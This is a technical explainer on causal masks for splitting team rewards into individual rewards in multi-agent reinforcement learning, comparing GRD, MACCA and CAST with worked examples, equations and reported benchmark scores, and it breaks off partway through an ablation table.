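# Learned causal masks as explanations of individual rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

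## What does it mean for a variable to drive an agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to find a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) that will earn it as much reward as possible over time.

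Some tasks need several agents, such as robots that share a warehouse. When the agents cooperate, they often all receive the same reward at each step, called the team reward. Researchers usually model this setting as a decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021) defines a Dec-POMDP as an MDP with several agents, one common reward function and a separate, possibly incomplete observation of the state for each agent.

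Agents learn poorly from a shared reward. If one robot makes a good move while its partner blunders, the team reward may fall, and the first robot becomes less likely to repeat the good move. As the number of agents grows, more of the change in each agent's reward is due to the others. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, or each moment, contributed to the shared outcome.

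Agents can perform much worse when they learn only from the sum of their rewards. In *MACCA*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2023) trained an existing algorithm, OMAR, on recordings of expert play in Cooperative Navigation, a simulated task in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, OMAR scored about 115 when it learned from each agent's own reward. When it learned only from the sum of those rewards, it scored about 44, and its results varied roughly twenty times as much.

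One remedy is to split the team reward into an individual reward for each agent. *TAR²*, introduced in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), does this with a neural network that scores contributions and a separate step that rescales the scores so that the shares add up to the team reward. MACCA (Multi-Agent Causal Credit Assignment) also splits the reward, and it learns a causal mask for each agent. The mask is a vector with one entry per state or action variable, set to 1 if the variable is a causal parent of that agent's reward and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues draw these masks as heatmaps and offer them as explanations of credit. How much the heatmaps explain depends on what "causal parent" means.

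### States as lists of variables

A mask requires a state with parts, but in the simplest kind of MDP a state is just a label. Kearns and Koller, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, instead describe a state as a list of variables, most of which have little effect on one another from one step to the next. A robot's next position may depend on its current position, velocity and orientation, but not on what it is carrying or how much paper is in the printer.

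As an example, two robots work in one aisle of a small warehouse. Three variables describe each robot: its position in metres, its load (1 if it holds a crate, 0 if not) and its battery charge in percent. Each robot chooses one action, its motor power. Robot 1 delivers crates. At each step it earns 3 points if it holds a crate, loses a point for every metre between it and a packing station at the 10-metre mark, and loses points equal to the square of its motor power. Robot 2 escorts robot 1. At each step it loses a point for every metre between them, and loses points equal to the square of its own motor power. The warehouse's log contains the states, the actions and the sum of the two rewards.

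A dynamic Bayesian network is a diagram of such dependencies over time. It has a node for each variable at each time step, and arrows into each node from the variables it directly depends on. In the warehouse, arrows run from some of the states and actions to each robot's individual reward, and from both individual rewards to the team reward. Other arrows run from the current states and actions to the states at the next step. The individual rewards are hidden nodes because they aren't in the log.

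By itself, such a network is a compact way to write down probabilities. Its arrows become causal only under a further assumption, which *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) includes in its definition of a structural causal model. In that definition, each variable has its own equation, with its parents and a noise term as inputs, and each equation represents an autonomous mechanism, so intervening on one leaves the others unchanged.

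That lets us define an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside instead of observing the values it takes. A technician who lifts robot 1 from the 6-metre mark to the 8-metre mark intervenes on its position. A causal parent of a variable has a direct arrow into that variable, so changing the parent alone can change the variable. Robot 1's position is a parent of robot 1's reward. An ancestor may act through a longer chain of arrows. A weak battery slows robot 1's motor and leaves the robot farther from the station at the next step, so the battery is an ancestor of the robot's later rewards, though not a parent of its reward at this step.

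Two assumptions connect the graph with recorded data. Under the Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given its parents. For example, if we know robot 1's position, load and motor power, its battery charge does not help predict its present reward. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from a missing path in the graph. This rules out effects that cancel along different paths, but such cancellation can occur in the warehouse. While robot 2 is behind robot 1 and robot 1 has not yet reached the station, robot 1 gains a point for each metre it advances and robot 2 loses one. With everything else fixed, the team reward does not change, although two paths lead to it from robot 1's position.

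### The masked reward equation

Wang and colleagues write the model in two lines:

$$r^i_t = f\left(c^{i,s\to r} \odot s_t,\; c^{i,a\to r} \odot a_t,\; i,\; \epsilon_{i,t}\right)$$

$$R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i_t$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are vectors listing the states and actions of all agents at time $t$. The two vectors $c$ are agent $i$'s state mask and action mask, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a 0 in a mask sets the corresponding variable to zero. The function $f$ computes agent $i$'s individual reward from the masked states and actions, the agent's number $i$, and random noise $\epsilon$. It needs $i$ as an input because all agents share one $f$. The team reward $R_t$ is the sum of the $N$ agents' individual rewards.

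For the warehouse, with the noise at zero, the masks look like this:

| | Position 1 | Load 1 | Battery 1 | Position 2 | Load 2 | Battery 2 | Power 1 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value now | 6 | 1 | 70 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask for robot 1's reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask for robot 2's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For robot 1, masking turns the six state values into (6, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the two actions into (1, 0). The robot holds a crate, stands 4 metres from the station and spends 1 unit of power, so its reward is 3 − 4 − 1 = −2. Robot 2's masked state is (6, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0). It is 2 metres from its partner with its motor off, so its reward is also −2, and the team reward is −4.

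Robot 2's mask has a 1 under robot 1's position. Such entries are the interesting ones because they mark where one agent's variables affect another agent's reward. In Cooperative Navigation, each agent has 18 state variables and 2 action variables. Each agent's masks have 60 entries in all, 40 of which are for other agents' variables.

Treating the team reward as a plain sum of individual rewards is a substantive assumption. In *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) object that a medic in a team game may be essential to the attackers' success without making a contribution that can simply be added to theirs. Their method, CAST, therefore allows the team reward to be a nonlinear mixture of the individual rewards. It also masks only the state variables and passes each agent's action to the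 reward function unmasked. Both methods assume that individual rewards underlie the team reward. Whether the log of a real team is enough to determine those rewards is a separate problem.

A static mask is the same at every time step, while a network computes a dynamic mask at each step from the current state and action. Suppose the warehouse changed its rules so that robot 2 lost points for distance only while robot 1 held a crate. A static mask for robot 2 would then need a 1 for both positions and for robot 1's load. A dynamic mask could set both positions to 0 whenever robot 1 was empty-handed, but keep the load at 1 because handing robot 1 a crate would immediately change robot 2's reward.

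A reward mask shows which variables an agent's reward depends on. These can differ from the variables its policy uses, so a heatmap of reward masks doesn't explain why a robot turned left. Robot 1's policy may well depend on its battery, sending it back to the charger at 15 percent, even though the battery's entry in its reward mask is correctly 0. Conversely, robot 2's reward depends on robot 1's position even if robot 2 has no sensor that could detect it. In MACCA, the reward model takes the joint state as input, while each policy receives only its own agent's observation.

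### Three readings of a 1

Suppose that the warehouse's log comes from shifts in which robot 1 always leaves a charger at the 0-metre mark with a full battery and loses 5 percentage points of charge per metre. Position and battery then carry the same information, so a charge of 70 percent always means that the robot is at 6 metres. Suppose also that a reward model trained on this log learns the state mask (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for robot 1, which includes load and battery but excludes position. Is the mask wrong?

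The claim is fine as a claim about prediction. In this log, the distance to the station is always the battery charge divided by 5, minus 10. At 70 percent charge the distance is 4 metres, so the model estimates robot 1's reward as 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, which is exactly right. Zeng and colleagues use the term association, or "seeing", for questions about what to expect of one variable after observing the value of another.

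The mask is also correct as a claim about the reward model. This model uses the battery and multiplies the position by 0, so the position cannot affect its output. A static mask guarantees this by construction. With a dynamic mask, a variable that is switched off may still affect the output, because the network that computes the mask takes every variable as input. Much of the work on explaining neural networks is likewise about the model. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues write in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* that SHAP, one of the most popular explanation techniques, often overlooks the causal structure of the problem, and they work on a variant based on interventions instead.

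The mask is false as a claim about the world. If a technician swaps in a full battery while robot 1 stands at the 6-metre mark, the robot's reward stays at −2. But with 100 percent as its input, the model predicts the reward for a robot at the charger, which is 3 − 10 − 1 = −8. If the technician moves the robot without changing the battery, the model's prediction stays the same even though the real reward changes.

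Only the claim about the world is causal, and the definition of a causal mask requires that claim. Anyone who wants to act on a heatmap, for example by redesigning the reward or deciding which sensor to repair, also needs it. In this example, however, the wrong mask fits the log exactly as well as the right one. A single battery swap would distinguish the two masks, whereas more data from the same shifts would not, however much was collected.

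In practice, too, a model can predict rewards accurately without learning accurate masks. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a toy game in which one agent has to deal with a monster and a treasure. The state has six coordinates, two each for the agent, the monster and the treasure. The correct masks are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) for the monster's part of the reward and (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) for the treasure's. A method that fitted its masks to estimates of long-run value learned these masks. The version that fitted them to the rewards themselves learned imprecise masks but still estimated the rewards accurately. This is one small game with a single agent, and the reward-based version had produced the better masks in other tests, so the result is weak evidence about which method learns better masks.

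Even a correct mask shows only which variables the reward depends on. It does not measure how much worse the team would have done if robot 1 had stayed at the charger. Work such as *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) approaches this counterfactual question by writing the whole MDP as a structural causal model.

### From factored decision processes to learned masks

The mask is a new notation for an old idea. In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt wanted to avoid planning algorithms that list every state, because this becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 54 yes-or-no variables, there are about 18 quadrillion states. A factored MDP is an MDP that represents each state as a list of variables and the transitions as a dynamic Bayesian network.

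*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a system administrator who looks after a ring of computers. A working machine is still working at the next step with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works, and 0.475 if the neighbour has failed. The administrator receives money for each working machine, so the reward is a sum of local functions. Each function depends on a small set of variables called its "scope", which is in effect a static mask. The paper also describes context-specific structure, a forerunner of the dynamic mask. In its example, a factory cell may receive parts from any other cell, but while it works on an order for a cylindrical part, only the cells with a lathe can affect it.

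In this early work, people supplied the graph themselves, so they did not need it as an explanation. Kearns and Koller take the graph as given and learn only the probabilities, reasonably arguing that the qualitative facts of a domain are often well understood. According to Grimbly and colleagues, Oliehoek and co-workers extended factored models to the multi-agent setting of Dec-POMDPs in 2008.

*AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) learns the graph together with the rest of the model. It represents the arrows as binary masks inside the transition and reward functions, with a 1 if and only if one variable influences the other. The purpose is transfer, such as adapting an agent that plays the video game Pong to a rotated screen with only a few new samples. This requires the reward's ancestors as well as its parents, so the minimal set of state variables contains every variable with an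 arrow into the next reward, every variable with an arrow into one of those, and so on.

AdaRL's data included a reward for every time step. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) does without per-step rewards. Its method, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), trains a single simulated robot that receives one number at the end of each episode. GRD treats this number as a sum of unseen rewards, one per step, and learns both those rewards and the masks that mark which state and action variables directly affect them. GRD also uses the masks to limit the policy's input to variables that affect the reward directly or indirectly. The derivation assumes a graph that never changes, no effects within a single time step, and no hidden common causes of the variables in the graph (unobserved confounders).

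MACCA keeps GRD's masked reward function but sums over agents instead of time steps. CAST divides a single end-of-episode reward among both time steps and agents. In all three methods, the log contains neither the mask nor the reward it describes, so training has to infer both from a total.

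## How are masks learned when only the team reward is recorded?

Only total rewards are recorded, so GRD, MACCA and CAST can't compare each predicted reward with a recorded one. Each method starts with a guess at the masks, uses it to compute rewards, and adds them up. It then adjusts the masks and the reward model together to bring the sum closer to the recorded total.

Matching the team reward is not enough to produce a useful mask, because a reward model with a mask of all ones receives every variable and can learn to give the irrelevant ones no weight. Most of the pressure to set mask entries to zero comes from a sparsity penalty, a second term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises). The number of blank cells in a heatmap therefore depends partly on how heavily the researchers weighted this penalty.

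### GRD: two numbers for every arrow

GRD is the simplest case, with one agent and one mask for all time steps. For every possible arrow into the reward, Zhang and colleagues use two adjustable numbers, ψ₀ in favour of the arrow and ψ₁ against it. No network computes these numbers from the state. They are free parameters that training adjusts directly, and together they give the probability that the arrow exists:

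$$P = \frac{e^{\psi_0}}{e^{\psi_0} + e^{\psi_1}}$$

For example, if ψ₀ is 1 and ψ₁ is 0, P is about 0.73. Ant, one of the simulated robots, has 111 state variables and 8 action variables, so its reward masks need 119 such pairs. GRD also learns masks for the arrows from the states and actions at one step to the states at the next. For Ant, these need another 13,209 pairs.

During training, GRD randomly draws a 1 for each arrow with probability P, and a 0 otherwise. An arrow with P = 0.73 is missing from about a quarter of the draws, so the reward network predicts sometimes with the variable and sometimes without it. If the predictions are much worse without it, training should raise P.

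Random draws make this adjustment difficult. Networks learn by gradient descent, which moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Finding that direction requires calculating how a tiny change in the parameter affects the loss. But a draw that came out as 1 will almost always still be 1 if P moves from 0.73 to 0.731, so the loss appears not to change.

Zhang and colleagues solve this with Gumbel-softmax, a technique from Jang, Gu and Poole. It starts by separating the randomness from the parameters. The computer draws two random numbers, g₀ and g₁, from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, adds them to ψ₀ and ψ₁, and compares the sums. The Gumbel distribution has the convenient property that ψ₀ + g₀ is the larger sum with probability exactly P. The technique then replaces the abrupt choice of the larger sum with a smooth one:

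$$y = \frac{e^{(\psi_0+g_0)/\tau}}{e^{(\psi_0+g_0)/\tau} + e^{(\psi_1+g_1)/\tau}}$$

The number τ is a "temperature" that controls how smooth the choice is. Suppose the random numbers are −0.2 and 0.5, so that the sums are 0.8 and 0.5. The mask entry y is then 0.57 at a temperature of 1 and 0.95 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature thus gives values close to 0 or 1 that still change smoothly with ψ₀ and ψ₁, so gradient descent can use them. A common variant rounds y to 0 or 1 for the prediction and keeps the smooth value for the gradient. This variant would fit Zhang and colleagues' description of their samples as binary.

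When GRD computes rewards for the policy to learn from, it drops the random numbers and sets each entry to 1 if ψ₀ is at least as large as ψ₁. An arrow with a probability of 0.51 then counts as much as one with a probability of 0.99.

The reward network multiplies the states and actions by their masks, joins the two masked vectors end to end, and passes them through fully connected layers to get one estimated reward, $\hat r_t$, for each time step. Training minimises the squared error of the sum:

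$$L_{\text{rew}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat r_t\right)^2\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, and $R$ is the return, the one number recorded for the whole episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but Zhang and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose robot 1 from the warehouse works alone and the log for a three-step shift contains only the total reward, −9. If the network estimates rewards of −4, −3 and −1, they sum to −8 and the squared error is 1. Estimates of −8, 0 and 0 would give the same error. Only other shifts, which the same network also has to fit, can favour one set of estimates over the other. In the experiments, each update of the reward network used four episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so as many as 4,000 estimates were fitted to four recorded totals.

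The penalty on the reward masks is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i \log P_i^{\,s\to r} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \log P_i^{\,a\to r}$$

where the sums run over the state variables and the action variables. Three similar terms cover the arrows between time steps. The logarithm falls as P falls, so minimising the loss pushes every probability towards 0.

The penalty pushes unlikely arrows down harder than likely ones. The derivative of log P with respect to ψ₀ is 1 − P, so the push on ψ₀ is λ(1 − P). An arrow with a probability of 0.99 gets a hundredth of the full push, while an arrow at 0.01 gets nearly all of it. An arrow that falls to 0.01 early in training also appears in only one draw in a hundred, which leaves few chances to discover that its variable is useful.

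Zhang and colleagues chose different penalty weights for different robots. The weight on state variables, λ₁, ranges from 10⁻⁷ for the Swimmer robot to 10⁻⁵ for Ant and several others. For Ant, the weight on actions, λ₂, is 0. If a picture of Ant's mask shows an arrow from every action to the reward, those arrows were learned with no penalty pushing the action entries off.

The masks between time steps are easier to train because the log contains the next state. A separate network predicts a probability distribution for each variable's next value, and training makes the recorded values as likely as possible under those predictions. GRD uses this network only to train these masks, not to plan or simulate experience. It needs the masks to find the variables that affect the reward indirectly.

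GRD trains the masks and the two networks while the robot is still learning. After each update, it relabels 256 recorded steps with its estimated rewards and uses these steps to improve the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. The improved policy then gathers new episodes, which join the data for the next round of mask learning.

### MACCA: a network that computes the masks

MACCA's log has a team reward for every time step, so each recorded reward has to be split into only one estimate per agent, or three estimates in Cooperative Navigation. However, Wang and colleagues train on recordings of earlier play, so the agents can't try a new move to settle a doubtful mask entry.

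GRD's free parameters can only produce a static mask. MACCA instead uses a network, with one part for the state mask and one for the action mask:

$$\hat c_t^{\,i,s\to r} = \psi_g^{s\to r}(s_t, a_t, i), \qquad \hat c_t^{\,i,a\to r} = \psi_g^{a\to r}(s_t, a_t, i)$$

The hats mark estimates. The network takes the states and actions of all agents at time $t$ and an agent's number $i$, and outputs that agent's masks at that time. Wang and colleagues say they use dynamic masks because multi-agent tasks have many variables and causal relationships may change over time.

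The model defines every mask entry as 0 or 1, but the network's outputs can lie in between. If MACCA multiplies each variable by its mask entry, an entry of 0.4 reduces the variable to 40 percent of its value. The entry isn't the share of random draws in which the arrow is present, because MACCA's equations, unlike GRD's, include no random draws.

The December 2023 MACCA preprint does not make clear whether the reward model multiplies states and actions by the masks. Its definition of the individual reward does, but its training loss lists the masks, states and actions as separate inputs, and the appendix's description of the model's layers does not settle the question. The GRD paper uses the same separate-inputs notation, and its appendix explains that the notation stands for multiplication. All five MACCA authors also worked on GRD, so the notation probably means multiplication in MACCA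 too.

When the variables are multiplied by the mask, a 0 blocks a variable's direct route into the reward model. If the model instead received the mask as an extra input alongside the unmasked variables, it could still use a variable whose entry was 0, and a heatmap of the mask then wouldn't even show correctly which variables the model uses.

The loss has the same two ingredients as GRD's:

$$L_{\text{m}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_t - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat r_t^{\,i}\right)^2\right] + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \hat c_t^{\,i,s\to r} \right\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \hat c_t^{\,i,a\to r} \right\rVert_1$$

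The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The penalty is thus λ₁ times the total of all state entries plus λ₂ times the total of all action entries. Unlike GRD's logarithm, it pushes a positive entry down equally hard whether the entry is 0.9 or 0.1. Wang and colleagues include it to remove redundant variables, make the model easier to interpret and reduce overfitting.

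### One training step by hand

In a simpler warehouse, the log contains just two state variables. The first is robot 1's distance from the packing station, now 4 metres, and the second is the gap between the two robots, now 2 metres. Robot 1 loses a point for each metre of distance, and robot 2 loses a point for each metre of gap. Their true rewards are −4 and −2, but the log records only their sum, the team reward of −6. The correct masks are (1, 0) for robot 1 and (0, 1) for robot 2.

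Suppose the mask network, partway through training, outputs (0.9, 0.2) for robot 1 and (0.5, 0.8) for robot 2. For simplicity, suppose also that the reward model outputs the negative sum of the masked variables.

Robot 1's masked variables are 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so its estimated reward is −4.0. Robot 2's are 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so its estimated reward is −3.6. The estimates sum to −7.6. The team reward is 1.6 higher, so the squared error is 2.56.

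The four mask entries add up to 2.4. Wang and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.007 for recordings of expert play, which makes the penalty 0.0168. There are no action variables here, so the λ₂ term is zero and the loss is 2.5768.

To lower the loss, gradient descent needs the slope for each mask entry. Raising an entry for distance by a small amount lowers the estimated sum by 4 times that amount, so the slope of the squared error is 2 × 1.6 × 4 = 12.8. For an entry for the gap, it is 2 × 1.6 × 2 = 6.4. The penalty adds 0.007 to each. With a step size of 0.01, and with the reward model held fixed, the distance entries fall by about 0.13 and the gap entries by about 0.06:

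| | Entry for distance | Entry for gap | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, before | 0.90 | 0.20 | −4.00 | −4 |
| Robot 1, after | 0.77 | 0.14 | −3.36 | −4 |
| Robot 2, before | 0.50 | 0.80 | −3.60 | −2 |
| Robot 2, after | 0.37 | 0.74 | −2.96 | −2 |

The estimates now sum to −6.32, and the squared error has fallen from 2.56 to about 0.10. But robot 1's estimate, which was exactly right before the step, is now off by 0.64. Its entry for distance moved away from the correct value of 1 by as much as robot 2's moved towards the correct value of 0.

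This is partly because the example is simple. In MACCA, training changes the weights of the mask network and the reward model instead of changing the mask entries directly, and both networks take the agent's number as input, so the agents' masks can change differently. The correction to the estimated rewards, however, works the same way in MACCA as in the example. The slope of the squared error with respect to an agent's estimated reward is −2 times the error in the total for every agent, so a single row of the log doesn't show whose reward the model got wrong.

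Other rows help only if they distinguish the agents. None would in this example, because swapping the two robots' masks changes neither the predicted totals nor the penalty. Whether richer data and a richer model remove this ambiguity is a question of identifiability.

The penalty was tiny compared with the error in this step, but it makes up more of the loss as the fit improves. Once the total is nearly right, the penalty determines which entries shrink among those the fit doesn't need. Its strength also depends on the units of the reward. If the warehouse counted each point as 100 points, the squared error would be 10,000 times as large but the penalty would stay the same, so λ₁ would have to be 10,000 times as large to have the same effect.

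Wang and colleagues also set the weights separately for each type of recording. λ₁ is 0.007 for expert play and 10⁻⁷, or 70,000 times smaller, for play by randomly initialised policies. Skilled and unskilled players of Cooperative Navigation receive their rewards under the same rules, so if the masks learned from random play turned out denser, the difference could come from the weaker penalty rather than from the causes of reward.

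### From soft masks to policies

With finite data, the penalty rarely drives an entry to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore set every entry below a threshold h to 0 before computing the rewards used to train the policies. They use h = 0.1 and cite similar thresholds in other work that learns causal graphs by gradient descent.

In the warehouse example, robot 1's entry for the gap fell to 0.14, which is still above the threshold, so the gap would continue to affect its estimated reward. A few more steps might reduce the entry to 0.08, and the threshold would then remove it. Entries above the threshold keep their values, so the resulting mask differs from both the vector of zeros and ones in the model's definition and the mask in the training loss, where no threshold is applied. The threshold also ignores the scale of the variables. A reward model can compensate for a small entry by giving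 the variable a large weight, so a variable with an entry of 0.08 may not be negligible.

MACCA then replaces the team reward in each batch of recordings with the agents' estimated rewards, and each agent trains its policy on its own estimates. MACCA recomputes the estimates for every batch, so they change as the masks do. Policy training starts before the reward model is fully trained, so the policies learn from poor estimates at first.

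The policies come from existing algorithms. Wang and colleagues use ones built around Q-values, which estimate how much discounted reward an agent will collect after taking a given action. With fixed recordings, the Q-value of an untried action can be far too high, and no new experience will correct it. CQL (conservative Q-learning) adds a term to the loss that lowers Q-values across all actions and raises them for the recorded ones. OMAR builds on CQL and also pulls each policy towards a promising action found by a gradient-free search. ICQ, as the MACCA preprint describes it, fits Q-values only to recorded actions, using a squared loss that weights errors in one direction more heavily than in the other.

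These algorithms receive only the estimated rewards, not the masks, so a good policy is at best indirect evidence that the masks are correct.

### CAST: mixing rewards before adding them

CAST has to fill in the most from the least. An episode of 100 steps with three agents has 300 individual rewards and a single recorded return. Zhang and colleagues describe how that return arises in three lines:

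$$r_t^n = f^n\left(C^n \odot s_t,\; a_t^n,\; \epsilon_{r,n,t}\right)$$

$$R_t = \sum_{n=1}^{N} g^n\left(r_t^1, \ldots, r_t^N\right)$$

$$Q = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R_t$$

The index $n$ now stands for the agent, and $Q$ for the return of the whole episode (not a Q-value). The mask $C^n$ is static and binary, with an entry for each variable of the joint state. The experiments used the agents' observations instead of the joint state, which was not available during training.

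In CAST, agent $n$'s reward function always includes its own action and no other agent's. If robot 2 lost points whenever robot 1 ran its motor hard, MACCA could record this with a 1 in robot 2's action mask, but CAST has no mask entry for it. Robot 1's action could still change later states that matter to robot 2, or change the team reward through the mixing function $g$, but it could not directly change robot 2's individual reward.

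The mixing function $g$ turns the individual rewards into an equal number of transformed rewards, which add up to the team reward. If $g$ leaves the individual rewards unchanged, the team reward is their plain sum. Otherwise, $g$ can represent contributions that depend on one another, such as those of a medic and an attacker.

Let $m$ be the medic's individual reward and $b$ the attacker's, and suppose that $g$ turns the pair $(m, b)$ into $(m,\; b\,e^m)$. With $m = 0$ and $b = 2$, the team reward is 0 + 2 = 2. With $m = 1$ and the same $b$, it is 1 + 2e, or about 6.4. Raising the medic's individual reward by one point raises the team reward by more than four. Individual rewards in CAST are therefore not shares of the team reward, and a reader can't check them by comparing their sum with it.

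Zhang and colleagues require $g$ to be invertible, so the transformed rewards must determine the individual rewards. The medic's function is invertible because the first transformed reward is $m$ itself, and dividing the second by $e^m$ gives $b$. A function that gave both agents the smaller of their two rewards would not be invertible, since (2, 5) and (2, 9) would both become (2, 2). Invertibility applies only to the step from individual to transformed rewards. Adding the transformed rewards together still loses information at every time step of the episode.

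CAST does the estimation with a predictor based on an identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). A variational autoencoder has one network that infers hidden variables from the data and another that reconstructs the data from those variables. In an iVAE, the distribution of the hidden variables also depends on something observed, which makes it possible to recover them under certain conditions. In CAST, the hidden variables of interest are the individual rewards. The AAMAS extended abstract specifies neither the training loss nor a sparsity penalty, so it doesn't explain how CAST determines that a mask entry should be 0.

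### Estimating links to the team reward directly

In *Causality-Aware Efficient Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues avoid hidden rewards by estimating which variables affect the team reward, which is recorded. They use the causal discovery algorithm DirectLiNGAM, which assumes that each variable is a linear function of its causes plus non-Gaussian noise. The algorithm assigns a strength to the link from each state variable to the team reward. They then mask the k state variables with the weakest links, with k chosen in advance, in the input to the network that combines the agents' Q-values.

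A separate run of the algorithm estimates the link from each agent's action to the team reward, and agents with stronger links get more encouragement to explore. This is a form of credit assignment, but it doesn't produce individual rewards or masks for them.

Using a recorded reward removes one source of ambiguity but leaves others. Cao and colleagues' action model includes only the actions and the team reward, not the state. Suppose robot 1 runs its motor harder when it is far from the station. Hard running will then coincide with low team rewards, and a model without the distance will attribute part of the distance's effect on the reward to the motor. Another drawback is that the fixed k determines how many variables the mask removes, regardless of how many are irrelevant.

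GRD, MACCA and CAST keep the individual or per-step rewards hidden and differ in how they connect them to the log:

| | GRD | MACCA | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One | Several | Several |
| Recorded reward | One number per episode | Team reward at every step | One number per episode |
| Variables with a mask entry | All states and actions | All agents' states and actions | All agents' states; own action always included |
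| Type of mask | Static, binary | Dynamic, with values in between | Static, binary |
| Source of the mask | Two free parameters per arrow | Network that takes states, actions and agent number | One binary vector per agent |
| From rewards to the recorded number | Sum over time steps | Sum over agents | Invertible mixing, then sums over agents and time steps |
| Fit | Squared error of the return | Squared error of the team reward | iVAE-based predictor; loss not in the extended abstract |
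| Sparsity penalty | Logarithm of each arrow's probability | L1 norm of the masks | Not in the extended abstract |
| Mask used for the policy's rewards | 1 if ψ₀ ≥ ψ₁, otherwise 0 | Entries below 0.1 set to 0, others unchanged | Binary |

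## Do better scores show that the masks are right?

Most of the published evidence for these masks consists of scores. In the GRD paper, Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that a method that earns more reward in evaluation has redistributed the reward better. MACCA's policies never receive the masks, so a score is only indirect evidence about the masks.

### How much the scores improve

Wang and colleagues tested MACCA on four kinds of recording. Some came from an expert policy, some from a half-trained "medium" policy, some from the practice that led up to the medium policy ("medium-replay"), and some from random policies. Three algorithms each learned once from the team reward and once from MACCA's estimated individual rewards. The figures below are from the 2023 preprint, which averages over five random seeds (repeated runs with different random starting points). They show OMAR's results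 in Cooperative Navigation, where 0 is the level of a random policy and 100 that of the expert:

| Recordings | OMAR with the team reward | OMAR with MACCA's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 44.7 ± 46.6 | 111.7 ± 4.3 |
| Medium | 49.6 ± 14.9 | 67.9 ± 16.9 |
| Medium-replay | 26.8 ± 15.2 | 33.2 ± 12.6 |
| Random | 22.9 ± 10.4 | 32.8 ± 9.5 |

The number after each ± is the standard deviation across runs. With five runs and a standard deviation of 46.6, OMAR's average on expert recordings is uncertain by about 21 points, and the gain of 67 points is more than three times that. On the other three recordings the gain is between 6 and 18 points, which is much closer to the noise. Still, MACCA raised the average score in all 36 combinations of algorithm, task and recording, across Cooperative Navigation and two chasing games from the same family of simulators.

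On the expert recordings, OMAR scored 114.9 with the true individual rewards, only about three points more than with MACCA's estimates. Wang and colleagues also trained MACCA's reward model on the true individual rewards instead of their sum, and the score was 113.7. So the estimates were nearly as useful as the true rewards for training a policy on these recordings. But comparing the policies' scores doesn't test whether the estimated rewards match the true ones, or whether the masks match the simulator's reward rule.

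The other tests used small battles from the video game StarCraft II, with three seeds. On the map 5m_vs_6m, where five marines fight six, MACCA raised the win rate on expert recordings from 0.44 to 0.73 for OMAR, from 0.02 to 0.63 for CQL, and from 0.38 to 0.88 for ICQ. The gains on medium recordings of the same map were smaller, between 0.04 and 0.18. Over four maps, MACCA again improved the average in all 33 combinations.

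The baselines are a reason for some caution. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines* (2024) examined five papers on learning from multi-agent recordings, including those that introduced OMAR and the multi-agent version of ICQ. It criticises inconsistent baselines and evaluation, and concludes that the field has probably advanced more slowly than researchers believed. A weak baseline can't fully explain MACCA's gain in Cooperative Navigation, though, because the same OMAR did very well there once it had the true individual rewards.

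Agents can also reach a high win rate without a mask or any other estimate of which variables affect each agent's reward. *MAGIC* (2026) reports that MAPPO, a standard algorithm that learns from the team reward, wins 90.5 percent of its battles on 5m_vs_6m. This win rate isn't directly comparable with MACCA's, because MAPPO learns by playing new battles.

Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for CAST on the family of simulators that includes Cooperative Navigation, and on variants of it. The AAMAS extended abstract gives no scores, so readers cannot tell from it how large the improvement is or how many runs support it.

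### Changing only the mask

The scores so far compare MACCA with algorithms that don't split the reward at all. A better test keeps the splitting and varies the mask. Wang and colleagues did this with OMAR on the expert recordings of 5m_vs_6m:

| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| OMAR with the team reward | 0.44 ± 0.04 |
| MACCA, every mask entry set to 1 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| MACCA, static learned mask, with threshold | 0.50 ± 0.01 |
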